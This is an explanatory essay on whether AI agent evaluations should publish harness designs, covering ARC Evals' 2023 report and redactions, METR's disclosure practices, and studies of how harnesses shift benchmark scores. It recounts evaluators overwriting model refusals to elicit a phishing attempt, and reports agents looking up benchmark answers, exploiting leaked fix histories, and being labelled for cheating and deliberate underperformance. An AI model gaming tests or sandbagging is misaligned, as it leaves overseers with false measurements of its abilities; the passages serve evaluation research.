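# Publishing AI agent evaluations when the results reveal how the agent was built

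## AI agents, their evaluation, and a 2023 report that left parts out

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take many steps toward a goal instead of giving a single answer. Companies, government institutes and independent groups test agents to learn what they can do, and especially whether they could do anything dangerous. Scores depend on both the model and the software around it, and a skilled programmer can often improve that software cheaply, without training anything. This makes publishing test results difficult, because readers cannot fully judge a score without knowing something about how the agent worked, but those details may also help people, including some with bad intentions, build a better one.

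The difficulty became public in 2023, when ARC Evals, the evaluations team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, published a report on agents, deliberately left parts of it out, and explained why. The team has since become a separate organization, METR, and now publishes much of the kind of material it held back then.

### How an agent works

The software around the model is the harness. Many researchers say "scaffold" or "scaffolding" and mean the same thing. A small task shows what a harness does. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, the ARC Evals report of 2023, used the instruction to summarize the file info.txt. A language model cannot open a file. It takes in text and produces text, and the harness has to do the rest:

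1. The harness sends the model a prompt with the goal and a list of possible actions, such as running a command or visiting a web page.
2. The model writes a line or two of reasoning (it needs to know what the file contains) and then an action, for instance the command `cat info.txt`, which prints the file.
3. The harness picks the command out of the model's text and runs it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one.
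4. The harness adds the reasoning, the command and the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole thing back to the model.
5. The prompt now includes the contents of the file, so the model can write the summary and declare the task finished.

A harder task may repeat this loop more than a hundred times. A prompt can hold only so much text, so the builder of the harness has to choose how to manage the agent's history. The simplest agent in the 2023 report dropped its earliest actions when space ran out and saved long outputs to a file it could read later. More elaborate agents could hand part of a task to a subagent that started with an empty history.

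Many improvements to an agent are small. GPT-4 often failed to print the Python variables whose values it needed, and the harness showed it only what it printed, so Kinniment and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions telling it to print any variable it needed to see. Agent design details include harness code, prompts, tool definitions and accounts of what made an agent work, and some are short enough to reveal in passing.

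An agent's transcript is the step-by-step record of what it read, wrote and did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that studying transcripts from nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks helped the team catch problems that would have undermined its claims about what the models could do. These problems are not visible from a score alone. But a complete, raw transcript also contains the prompts and the exact format in which the harness and the model exchange text, so publishing it reveals a good part of the harness.

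### Testing what an agent can do

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. This difference affected how Kinniment and colleagues ran their 2023 evaluation. GPT-4 and Claude often refused tasks that looked unethical, so the human overseers replaced "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. One run, a simulated phishing attack, involved ten such refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions. Kinniment and colleagues reasoned that a criminal might obtain a model without the training that produces refusals, so the refusals offered little reassurance about what the model could do.

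Getting a model to show its full ability in a test is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, a better harness or further training. When ARC Evals announced the report, the team wrote that the quality of the harness and prompts seemed to affect its agents significantly, and that there were many ways to make the agents more capable.

In later guidelines on how much elicitation is enough, METR asked evaluators to give the agent, at a minimum, room for written reasoning, a command line, and some way to handle tasks too long for one prompt. Evaluators should then read through the failures and sort them. If the harness cut off the task instructions by mistake, the failure is spurious, and the evaluator should fix the problem or even count the run as a success. If the model reasoned badly about a difficult technical concept, the failure probably counts. Evaluators have some discretion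 over failures where a fix would help on that task but hurt on others. METR described the guidelines as informed guesswork that it had not yet fully tried out. It said outsiders could check the sorting by reading the transcripts.

### What ARC Evals published in 2023

The report was about what ARC Evals called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system with this ability could make money, use it to buy computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy failed. ARC Evals worried that once many copies of a system were running outside human control, nobody could put a reliable limit on the harm they might do.

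Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. These ranged from finding a password in a filesystem to harder tasks such as retraining an open model to handle longer texts or obtaining a student's university login by phishing. The student was a volunteer, and no phishing email went to an outsider. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run the report describes, the agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the Harvard login page, and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong element on a web host's sign-up page.

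The team concluded from this that its agents were far from autonomous replication, and that casual users of these models were highly unlikely to come close unless they could fine-tune them (train them further). The second conclusion holds only if the four agents were about as good as anyone could build with moderate effort from public techniques. The team believed they were, but readers of the report had little means of checking this.

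The 2023 report includes specifications for all 12 tasks, a description of the loop, a list of each agent's features, and two narrated runs, but not the code. In an appendix on managing the risks of their own work, Kinniment and colleagues say they also left out complete transcripts "displayed with our raw scaffolding formats" and more detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses, and that this list is not exhaustive. The phrase about formats suggests that they worried more about the harness than about anything the agents had done. They masked the harness's exact syntax even in a short excerpt from a run.

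The appendix gives only a brief reason for its redactions, a concern about making dangerous systems easier to produce. ARC Evals explained its thinking more fully in a separate statement, which described the appendix's "some redactions" as "significant redactions". Its best guess was that fuller publication would have reduced risk on balance and done little to advance dangerous capabilities. But it saw some danger, since the creator of Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, had named a description of ARC Evals' tests as an inspiration. Some of the people who had reviewed a draft for this kind of risk also had significant concerns. With no consensus, little public discussion and only an early analysis of its own, ARC Evals decided to "err on the side of caution for the time being". Safety researchers could ask for more material, and ARC Evals would share some with AI developers and policymakers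 and might publish the rest later.

ARC Evals held back material that it thought was probably better published, which is odd but not unreasonable. It did so because other people had doubts, and because a team can still release a transcript later but cannot take it back once it is published.

The redactions may not have kept much from anybody. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes a programmer's attempt to build an agent similar to the simplest of the four, using GPT-4, a command line and a web browser. The agent completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed, and it also set up a Bitcoin wallet. It fell short of them on one harder task, installing an open model on a rented server, and the programmer did not attempt the last three tasks. One person's hobby project is weak evidence, but it fits ARC Evals' claim that its agents used publicly known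 techniques, and it suggests that the missing code was no real obstacle to matching the results. The reproduction does not show whether the missing accounts of strengths and weaknesses would have helped someone exceed those results.

### Four kinds of information

ARC Evals referred readers to an essay by Paul Christiano for the case in favor of publishing more. Christiano co-wrote the report but wrote the essay in his own name. He lists four items of information that his argument covers, and the 2023 report treated each one differently.

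1. Tasks and evaluation frameworks for agents. ARC Evals published these, down to the instructions for setting up and grading each task.
2. The results of evaluating particular agents. ARC Evals published these in pooled form: a chart gave the number of agents that completed each task, but not which ones.
3. Discussion of agents' qualitative strengths and weaknesses. The report has some of this in the two narrated runs, and ARC Evals removed the longer account.
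4. Information about agent design that may amount to a small improvement on the state of the art. ARC Evals described its designs in outline and kept back the code, the full prompts and the raw transcripts.

Some kinds of information in an evaluation report are more useful than others to someone who wants to build an agent. The specification for a task like counting the dogs in a picture reveals nothing about the harness, and a score reveals very little. A remark that the agent keeps clicking the wrong element is more useful because a builder can learn from it what needs fixing, and design information can include the fix itself.

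Christiano defends publishing design information only insofar as it is "hard to decouple from evaluation results". Suppose a team finds a better way to manage an agent's memory. If it can report its scores intelligibly without describing the method, Christiano's defense doesn't cover publishing the method. His defense applies only when readers cannot understand or believe a result without knowing some of the design. The size of the dispute depends on how common such results are, which is an empirical question.

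### What METR publishes now, and what it keeps back

ARC Evals had described its caution as temporary, and METR's later practice is much more open. METR now publishes its standard agents, explains how its harnesses work and releases thousands of transcripts.

METR's *Autonomy evals guide* brought together a task suite, the elicitation guidelines and a basic software workbench, and METR also supplied some baseline agents. Evaluators who wanted to work at scale had to write to METR for access to the full infrastructure. By January 2026 this restriction mattered less, because METR had moved its testing from in-house software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR announced the move in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and put the data behind its estimates in a public repository.

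METR also names its harnesses now. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's ReAct and Triframe harnesses with two commercial products. ReAct is a plain loop of acting, looking at the result and acting again. Triframe is more complicated. Before every action, one subagent gives strategic advice, several others propose actions in parallel, and several more rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated action. A competent programmer could build something similar from that description, but this isn't necessary because METR's agents are public.

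Many agent transcripts are public, but not all. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 agent runs, mainly from the HCAST and RE-Bench task suites, which METR labeled for cheating, deliberate underperformance and similar behavior. METR released 7,179 of the runs and held back those on tasks that were not already public, both to keep a reserve of unseen examples and to avoid contamination. If a test's tasks and solutions circulate online, developers may end up training models on them, and later scores will overstate what the models can do. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR sorts HCAST tasks into four levels of privacy, from tasks that only METR has seen to tasks available with their solutions.

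Most of the other material that METR withholds belongs to somebody else. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists unreleased models, their capabilities, and which developer supplied them as closely guarded. Staff refer to each such model by an animal codename, even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. METR shares its own methods and tasks more freely among staff, and eventually publishes much of that work. For each confidential evaluation, however, METR makes a secret copy of its agent code that only people on the project can open, so a change to the harness for an unreleased model starts out private even though the standard harness is not.

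METR (2026) later divided its data into four classes by sensitivity. The two lower classes contain transcripts from public models. The third contains transcripts from private models and any transcript that includes a hidden chain of thought, the written reasoning that a developer does not show to ordinary users. The top class is for developers' secrets, such as model architectures, training processes and release dates. In May 2026, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed a database of unpublished evaluation data, which accidentally included some data from private models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR believes that no attacker exploited it.

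Secrets of this kind give developers some say over what an evaluator can publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. The companies could redact their own non-public information but had no right to approve the report. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval. METR committed to flagging a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also let any company drop out silently before approving the use of its non-public information.

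## Why a score may be unreadable without the agent's design

Christiano's defense requires that a result be inseparable from the agent's design. How often that is true depends largely on how much of the score comes from the harness rather than the model. Researchers measured the harness's contribution repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and their estimates range from less than one percentage point to 48.

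### Four ties between a result and a design

A score may have no clear meaning unless the reader knows which harness was used. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks from real software projects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of them in a harness that Scale AI, the benchmark's maker, used for many models, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) points out that the top six models were only 4.9 points apart in Scale's harness. Changing the harness changed one model's score by about twice that gap. A reader who sees 55.4% next to a rival's score from Scale's harness will credit the model with a lead that may come from Claude Code.

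Readers may also understand a score but have no way to check it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They had to discard the results from one harness, built for airline customer service tasks, because of a data leak, which they found only by searching the logs with software. In other logs, they found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks.

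Even a trivial design choice can affect how a score should be read. The SWE-bench Pro tasks came with each project's full version history, which contained the correct fix. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by a company that sells tools for coding agents, reports that the harness SWE-agent hid the history folder when it listed files, while the simpler mini-SWE-agent did not. A user who ran Claude Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent found that the model exploited the history on 21 of 100 tasks, which readers would not have suspected from the score alone.

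Some results cannot be reported without revealing the agent's design, because the finding is that a design change raised the score. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games that come with no instructions. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled in the official harness because the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and cut off old material when space ran out. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old material instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores as 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% with the two changes. That is nearly a fivefold rise, so the "tripled" in OpenAI's title probably refers to a different baseline.

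Finally, the evaluator may have had to build a better agent to get the result. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 study how another model, LongCat-2.0, behaved on three optimization tasks and then revise the harness over four rounds. LongCat-2.0's average score rose by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new instructions were essentially to work out what the grader rewards, try one larger change when progress stalls, and protect the best version from late mistakes. LongCat-2.0 already had the ability, but measuring it required the revised harness.

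Two of these connections between results and design are partly unavoidable. Stating a finding about a method reveals the method, and a model can only be scored in some harness, even if the harness is only a few lines of code.

However, some claims require readers to know less about the harness than others. The name of a public harness is often enough, and some claims don't require even that. Readers can understand "Some agent built on this model completed the task" without knowing the harness, because one success proves it. "This model cannot do the task" is much harder to support, because it covers every harness that a competent person might build, and one team's failures are evidence for it only to the extent that the team's harness was good. ARC Evals' 2023 conclusion about casual users was a claim of this second kind.

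Readers can check a score to some degree without seeing the harness, by relying on someone else who has seen it. Publishing a transcript doesn't have to reveal the whole design either, because an editor can often remove the prompts and leave the actions. An evaluator who invented a better agent can also publish only the score, but readers then have to take it on trust. The evaluator faces a dilemma only when the harness is new and readers need to know about it, since naming an ordinary public harness gives nothing away.

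### Splitting a score into model and harness

The idea that an agent is a model plus a harness is now standard. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define it that way, and credit SWE-agent with first showing that a redesigned interface raises scores while the model stays the same. Zhang and colleagues turn the idea into a measurement. They write B(M,H) for the score of model M in harness H. If an evaluator tests several models in several harnesses, the variance of all the scores splits exactly into three parts:

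Var[B(M,H)] = Var over models of (average over harnesses) + Var over harnesses of (average over models) + interaction

The model part is large if some models do better than others on average, and the harness part is large if the same is true of harnesses. The interaction is whatever remains, and it is large if particular models do unusually well or badly in particular harnesses.

One example is a set of four scores that Zhang and colleagues quote from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). The tasks are 50 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. SWE-agent is a harness specialized for editing code, and the HAL Generalist is a multipurpose one.

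| | SWE-agent | HAL Generalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 51 |
| GPT-5 Medium | 46 | 12 | 29 |
| Average | 57 | 23 | 40 |

The two models' averages each lie 11 points from the overall average of 40, so the model part is 11², or 121. The two harnesses' averages each lie 17 points from 40, so the harness part is 17², or 289. The four scores lie 28, 6, 6 and 28 points from 40, and the average of the squares of those distances is 410. The model and harness parts add up to 410, so the interaction is zero, because both models scored exactly 34 points lower with the Generalist.

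A reader who knows only that the two models ran in the same harness can therefore conclude that Sonnet 4.5 was 22 points better, but cannot tell whether it solves two thirds of such tasks or one third. This is a problem for safety evaluations, which are usually meant to establish whether a model can do something dangerous at all, rather than whether it does it better than a competitor.

The leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, confirms the four scores, but they are rough. Each comes from a single run on 50 tasks, so one task is worth two points. A 34-point gap is 17 tasks, which is too many to attribute to luck, but the interaction of exactly zero is a coincidence. SWE-agent's run with Sonnet 4.5 cost about $506, compared with $128 for the Generalist's, so part of SWE-agent's advantage may come from doing more work.

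The ranking of models can also change with the harness. On the same page, o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, scored 54 in SWE-agent and 6 in the Generalist, beating GPT-5 by 8 points in the first and losing to it by 6 in the second. These leads are four tasks and three tasks, small enough to be chance. For this pair, the model part is 0.25 and the interaction part is 12.25. With two models and two harnesses, the order reverses exactly when the interaction part is larger than the model part. If *a* is half the gap between the two models' averages, and *c* is the amount by which one pairing beats what the averages predict, then the gap between the models is 2(*a* + *c*) in one harness and 2(*a* − *c*) in the other. These have opposite signs only if *c* is larger than *a* in absolute value. Here *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 3.5.

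A much bigger reversal occurred on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published computational research. In a harness called CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%, ahead of the 44.4% that the leaderboard lists under "Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)". In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.2% and Opus 4.1 only 42.2%. Sonnet went from about 7 points behind to 20 points ahead, though the Sonnet runs may have used different reasoning settings, so the change of harness may not explain the whole difference.

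Zhang and colleagues prefer an example in which the harness barely changed. They report that adding WarpGrep, a subagent that searches code and returns only the relevant passages, reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, and they take this as evidence of an interaction. Morph, which makes WarpGrep and ran the tests in March 2026, reports a gain of 2.1 to 2.2 points for every model it tested. Because these gains are nearly equal, two models that both receive the tool can swap places only if they started within 0.1 points of each other. The reversal more likely comes from comparing one model with the tool to the other without it. If so, it is not an interaction in the sense of the formula. It still matters to readers, because one unreported search tool is enough to change the order of two closely matched models on a leaderboard.

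Zhang and colleagues accept two ways to compare models fairly. A locked-harness protocol runs every model in one specified harness. For example, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all in mini-SWE-agent. This gives a clean ranking, but only for that harness, which may suit some models better than others. A factorial protocol tests at least two models in at least two harnesses and reports all the variance components and the number of ranking reversals. It costs more, but it can show whether a ranking depends on the harness.

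Harnesses with the same name can also have different settings. According to Morph, some entries on Scale's supposedly standardized leaderboard had a limit of 50 turns and others had a limit of 250.

### How much the harness changes scores

In their own factorial test, Zhang and colleagues ran each pairing of three models and three harnesses twice on 100 programming tasks. Their simplest harness did not compress long histories, retry failed actions or check the agent's output. Their fullest harness did all of this and could also return to an earlier state after a mistake. Switching from the simplest harness to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved them by 2.5 to 5 points. Harnesses accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as models, and changing the harness reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons.

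The ratio of 7.8 should not be read as universal, and Zhang and colleagues do not present it that way. They picked models that were already close together on another leaderboard, which probably made the effect of the model small. They also included a harness with most of the useful features removed, which probably made the effect of the harness large. Three of the six reversals are uncertain too, because each depends on a lead of half a point, or one task in one run.

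The largest gap in a controlled comparison is 28 points, on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses: the plain ReAct loop, a planner-actor-rater team, and a design that writes a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the team. GPT-5.5's scores in its best and worst harnesses were only 6 points apart.

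The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two harnesses (a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor), so the comparison mixes the effects of the loop and the tools.

Other studies found much smaller effects on scores. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and the largest difference had a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 18 points. (Their breakdown of failures implies slightly lower pass rates and a largest difference of 10 points.) But the harnesses differed widely in their use of tokens, the chunks of text that models process and developers bill for. OpenCode used about 40 times as many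 tokens per solved task as Goose (1.1 million against 28,000 with the model Qwen 3.6 Plus).

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the biggest of these coding studies, found a similar pattern. It tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. The task explained 31.7% of the variance in individual pass-or-fail outcomes, the model 2.65%, the harness 0.29% and the interaction of model and harness 0.36%. The rest was variation from run to run. The model therefore explained about nine times as much of the variance as the harness, roughly the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found.

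Applying the formula for B(M,H) to each study's published scores puts them on one scale, in squared percentage points:

| Scores from | Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-bench Verified Mini* (Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) | 2 models × 2 harnesses | 121 | 289 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 0.6 | 16.7 | 1.8 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 14.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

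In a comparison from February 2026, METR tested whether commercial harnesses, which companies have put great effort into, beat its own simple ones. It compared the agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR randomly resampled its data many times to see how stable the result was. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The commercial harnesses may have done poorly partly because companies designed them for users who check in on the work. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even though there was no user.

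Li and colleagues also found that the harness had little effect on models' best scores. They ran three models in three harness settings on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The models ranked in the same order in every setting, and no model's best-of-three score differed by more than 0.035 between settings. Average scores differed slightly more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi K2.7 Code, because some harnesses made its runs more consistent.

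On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, scores varied widely with the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one with different memory and context handling, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes this gap of about 30 points to the special test setup. The settings can also change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% was far behind Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but its 38.3% under different settings put it ahead.

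François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the test. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer, if developers report them along with the cost. This is a sensible rule for a competition, and it means that the fair score depends on disclosure.

Harnesses can affect tests of behavior as well as tests of ability, and a small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks and found that the type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. Two of the three harnesses changed average scores by less than a point. The third divided questions among several subagents and lost the multiple-choice options in the process, which lowered average scores by 7.3 points. On a test of whether models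 flatter users, that harness made Claude Opus 4.6's score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4's 18.8 points better.

### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of harnesses. METR, Dan and colleagues, and Vats and Golev all compared harnesses that competent people had built for serious use. Zhang and colleagues compared a deliberately bare harness with a full one, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared a general harness with a specialized one. It can be true both that a poor harness lowers a model's score by 30 points and that the good public ones score within a few points of each other. This is mildly reassuring for publication, because the designs that make the biggest difference are often already public.

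The type of task matters too. In a programming task, much of what the agent has done is saved in the files, which the agent can reread if the harness drops part of its history. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent has to work out the rules as it plays, and what it learned may exist only in its earlier reasoning. If the harness discards that reasoning, the agent has to start over. This is probably why two memory settings had such a large effect there.

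The scoring rule makes the effect look even larger. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the benchmark squares the ratio of human actions to the agent's actions on each level. An agent that halves its actions on a level can therefore quadruple its score there, up to the cap.

A budget can hide a difference between harnesses or create one. Vats and Golev gave agents up to 15 minutes per task and set no limit on tokens, so OpenCode could use 40 times as many tokens as another harness and still finish with a similar pass rate. Under a tight token limit, its pass rate might have fallen sharply. METR checked for this effect by raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million. The time horizon barely changed, so the harness was not short of tokens in that case.

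It is harder to tell whether stronger models depend less on the harness. Dan and colleagues' results suggest that they do, since Inkling was far more sensitive than the two better models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. But those two solved about 96% of the tasks or more in every harness, so their scores had little room to differ. Starace expected the most capable models to be the least sensitive but, with the spoiled runs excluded, found this only on the easier questions. On those questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest for Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three.

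The harness probably matters most on tasks that a model can only just do. Almost any harness will work on easy tasks, and even a better one may not help on tasks that are far too hard. If so, a stronger model needs less support for any particular task, but the harness still matters on the harder tasks that are now at the edge of its ability. GPT-6.2 Astra gained about 30 points from an adapted setup on a benchmark where every leading model had scored below 1% in March 2026. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities concentrate on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, because it doesn't take an elaborate test to show that a model can do something easy.

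Evaluators can still publish a good deal without revealing their designs. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the harness made absolute scores hard to predict but left the rank order stable. A locked harness is usually enough to rank models that differ clearly, and readers don't need to know how it works. They probably need more detail about the harness if the models are nearly tied or the report estimates the most that a model can do.

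### What a "small improvement" can mean

Based on the measurements, the "small improvement" in Christiano's argument could mean several things, and a design can be a small improvement in one sense and a large one in another.

WarpGrep's gain was about two benchmark points. Zhang and colleagues observe that papers often treat shifts of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in models. But in a 50-task test, a two-point gain is a single task, too little to detect. Even with 642 tasks, Dan and colleagues report a standard error of 0.6 to 1.4 points for each pairing of model and harness, so an evaluator who has made a two-point improvement may not know it.

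An improvement can also reduce the cost without changing the score. Morph reports that WarpGrep cut the cost by 15.6% and the time by 28% with Claude Opus 4.6. The 40-fold difference in tokens between Goose and OpenCode is much larger. Someone who switched from OpenCode to Goose might see no change in the pass rate but could run dozens of agents for the price of one. A report that measured only the pass rate would not show this improvement.

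A change that takes one sentence to describe can have a large effect on an agent's score. OpenAI's two settings, for example, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 30 points. Such changes are the most troublesome for anyone trying to withhold a design, because they are easy to reveal by accident.

Some large gains, however, apply to few tasks. The harness that Li and colleagues' optimizer produced raised scores by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop it, by 0.06 on similar tasks, and by 0.03 on similar tasks with a different model. It showed no clear gain on unrelated tasks. In an early test of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so publishing that harness would have helped people with only the first game.

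Gains from a harness can be roughly compared with progress in models. In the same harness, Claude Code, the score on CORE-Bench Hard rose from 46.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) to 62.2% with Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), or about 4 points a month. At that pace, a two-point gain from a harness would equal about two weeks of model progress, though the conversion is loose because the benchmarks differ. Zhang and colleagues also list a case in which better prompts, added software and self-checks raised a fixed model's score from 52.8% to 66.5% on a set of command-line tasks, which would equal about three and a half months.

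## Whether publishing small design improvements speeds up AI

An improvement worth a few benchmark points could still do harm if it helps people build powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. Christiano accepted this in his 2023 essay. He expected sharing information about agents to bring more money and better research into the field, and he argued for sharing it anyway. He was not neutral, since he ran ARC Evals' parent organization and had encouraged the team to evaluate agents, but he said he had encouraged the work because he already believed the arguments for it.

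His case has five premises:

1. The risk from AI falls when more people understand what AI can do.
2. Published evaluations teach outsiders more than they teach developers.
3. The benefits of publishing are perhaps 5 to 10 times the cost of speeding up AI.
4. Agents that work in steps people can read are a safer route to powerful AI than larger models.
5. Making the easy improvements now leaves fewer to make later, when AI is more dangerous.

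Premises 1 to 3 support sharing information about AI capabilities in general. Premises 4 and 5 suggest that faster progress on agents would do little harm and might even help. Christiano told a commenter that either argument was enough by itself, and that the first was probably more important.

### Whether wider understanding makes AI safer

Christiano thought developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions. For example, how well a company should guard a model against theft depends on how much harm a thief could do with it. Even a careful developer can fail by wrongly assuming its model can't tell a test from real use. He also thought governments respond largely to evidence of dangerous abilities. He guessed realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

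Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, agreed that people need to see what AI can do but doubted that anyone would use the knowledge well. He knew of no workable plan for responding when dangerous abilities appeared, and he worried that tests would create a false sense of security. He wanted people to work on hard limits right away. Soares was answering a 2023 survey about funding better measurements of AI, but his objection applies equally to Christiano's essay.

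People have since proposed plans. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Anthropic's chief executive had already called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed that all laboratories accept a common limit on one measure of their models' training. These are only proposals, so they don't settle whether Soares was right.

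A dispute about which models the law should cover provides better evidence for Christiano's view. Anthropic had supported a threshold of 10^26 training operations as a starting point for regulation in California. In December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had needed less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic now recommends a threshold ten times lower. The disclosure was about training, not agents, but without it a legislator could have written a rule that missed some of the most capable models.

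### Who learns from a published evaluation

People who work with language models every day have a good sense of what the models can do, so Christiano expected a published evaluation to teach them little. He expected politicians, the public and researchers in other fields to learn much more. He also thought that the people pushing hardest for faster progress were already limited by computing power, money and trained staff, so making them more enthusiastic wouldn't speed them up much.

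By late 2026, insiders had a much clearer view of AI progress than outsiders. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. According to thezvi, the public models alone could support the view that progress had not sped up apart from one jump, but the unreleased models rule that out.

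Secrecy can also leave safety researchers behind. One commenter on Christiano's essay recalled that a few people had known agents like Auto-GPT were coming, but many others who worried about AI safety were unprepared. Developers were discussing such systems freely at the time.

But investors are outsiders too, and what they learn can speed up AI. METR's best-known graph shows the growth in agents' time horizons. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) suspects, based on anecdotes, that the graph influenced significant investment. This is weak evidence, but Christiano himself acknowledged the mechanism.

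Another commenter worried that laboratories would compete for the best score on ARC Evals' test, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task. ARC Evals replied that its pooled results already made models hard to compare. The worry was reasonable, given that METR now publishes time horizons for individual models and OpenAI has publicly explained how it raised its score on ARC-AGI-3.

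Publishing scores causes this kind of competition, and withholding the harness does nothing to prevent it. In a later discussion of tests of AI's scientific ability, one participant argued that benchmarks and good results push AI forward more than simple harnesses do. His example was a system from the company Sakana AI that carried out research projects from start to finish, with limited success. He thought its exact harness mattered less than the news that a language model could do this at all. If he was right, an evaluator who publishes a striking score but not the harness is withholding the less important information.

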